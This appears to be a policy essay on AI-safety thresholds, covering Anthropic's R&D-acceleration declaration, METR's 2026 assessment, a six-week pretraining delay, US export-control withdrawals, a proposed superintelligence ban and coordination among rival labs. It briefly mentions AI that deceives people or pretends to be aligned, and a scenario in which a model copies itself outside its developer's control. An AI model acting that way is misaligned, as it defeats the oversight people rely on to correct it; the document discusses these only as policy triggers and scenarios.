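| Two members of Congress propose banning superintelligence | Forecasts about systems that nobody has built | A pause in advanced AI development | Congress could repeal the law, but research teams might have scattered |

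### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement, meaning two years of normal progress in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones.

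METR had just published the best outside evidence on the question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates scores on an index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

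The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so the measurements could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. That figure depends on a model of how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

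An earlier disagreement shows how close the judgement was. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company considered it plausible in the private version of the same report that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

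Anthropic had a good reason to act on an expectation. Test scores measure research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them to show a faster trend will recognise the change late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that this had happened to it before. The declaration also commits the company to fairly little. Zinner describes the policy as a plan to record important AI development work, look for threats from staff and AI systems, test its models' alignment, improve its security and publish reports that outsiders review. These measures are worth taking even if the true factor is 1.5.

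The same evidence would have given much weaker support for stopping the research. Outsiders also can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not name the future models, the acceleration it expected or the date. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping competitors. A threshold based on what a company expects lets a careful company act early, but a less careful company could avoid acting by expecting less acceleration.

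### A delay of six weeks

In September 2026, while METR was at work, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's first filing in October as showing that it would not slow down alone. A month later it did so, to a limited extent. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the longest stage of training, until January, but would continue smaller experiments.

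In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that one company's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because training is only one stage of the company's work, and its other research and its rivals' projects would continue.

The delay could still be useful. Amodei said its purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks might be enough to fix a weakness that would let someone steal the model. The forecast of two to three days measures only the postponement. To judge the whole benefit, we would need to know what Anthropic's engineers achieved in that time and how likely the problems they fixed were to cause harm. For now, the delay is better evidence that a company can act before an incident forces it to than it is evidence that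 such delays make people much safer.

### Export controls and a proposed ban

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls (rules about sending technology abroad) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

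A 19-day withdrawal is easier to justify on thin evidence than a permanent ban because the government can correct a mistake, but it still interrupts the work of customers who depend on the models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. Officials may have good reasons to keep a dangerous test result secret, but they could publish the kinds of ability they test for and the appeals procedure. Without that information, a company can't plan for the next withdrawal, and citizens can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every developer.

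The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law.

Like the buffer in an if-then commitment, the ban on precursor traits would stop developers before superintelligence exists. The breadth of those traits therefore reflects a forecast of how quickly a system that has them could become superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover systems people already use, which is the usual drawback of a wide margin. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would also need a careful definition, because if METR is right that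 AI already causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, loose wording could forbid ordinary programming assistants.

Whether the threshold formula supports the act depends on disputed numbers. If the act cost as much as the €1 trillion pause but removed half the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold would fall from 10% to 2%. The worried group in the 2023 study, who put the risk at 20%, would then support it. The sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, would reject the act even if it removed all the risk, because the threshold would still be 1%. The worried group would also reject it if it removed less than 5% of the risk, which could happen if developers moved to other countries.

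The strongest public evidence accompanied one of the least demanding decisions, Anthropic's promise of more monitoring, which it made after METR examined internal data. The act would impose far greater burdens based on forecasts that experts still dispute.

### When a trigger is reached

A commitment made in advance is useful only if people keep it when it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had committed to pausing release and development as needed to meet its own safety requirements. In the policy in force in November 2026, the company separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The forum post *retroactive if then commitments* imagines triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that seems to deceive people or pretends to be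 aligned. It argues that AI has met or nearly met them all, so companies should pause.

The post's author wrote with hindsight and could choose triggers that had already occurred. Commitments that people wrote down in 2020 would be a fairer test. But the worry behind the post is reasonable, because people get used to each new ability and may stop seeing it as a warning.

An organization can have good reasons to change a threshold. The Environment Agency moved its deadlines on the Thames after reviewing new measurements, and published its reasons. An AI company, however, can profit from raising its threshold. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a change if the company had explained it before seeing test results that showed keeping the old threshold would cost it money.

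Tests also become less useful over time. MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to human experts' score of roughly 90%, and later models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart. Sarma and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some questions during training. Their 2026 table of indicators describes AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but scores on that test reached 94% by September.

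If-then commitments have a particular problem because developers often use tests that are easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy biology test probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but passing doesn't show that it can. Once every new model passes, developers can no longer use the test to show that a model is safe, and they have to choose between adding safeguards without proof of danger and finding a harder test.

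### Rivals without a shared plan

Companies also set different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a developer has crossed one. Karnofsky accepted that early commitments might need an escape clause, under which a company could stop complying if a rival without similar safeguards was close to building a more capable model. The clause protects careful companies from losing to reckless ones, but it makes each commitment depend on the others. Suppose five developers with equally good models each have an independent 80% chance of keeping their commitment. The chance that all five keep it, leaving none with grounds to use the clause, is about 33%.

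Another weakness, according to Mengesha (2026) in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is that companies have planned mainly to prevent disasters and much less to respond together if prevention fails. He cites experiments in which people could avoid a shared loss if together they contributed enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies face a similar difficulty if they disagree about where the danger begins and don't know what their rivals will do.

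He proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control but then stops improving. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then find gaps before a crisis, such as two companies each expecting a cloud provider to shut the model down when the provider had no plan to do so.

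The participants would not need to agree on the probability of any scenario, and writing most plans would cost far less than delaying training. Getting companies to follow the plans would be harder. Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bonds would have to be large, because a company that stood to earn €2 billion by ignoring its trigger would have little reason to fear losing €100 million.
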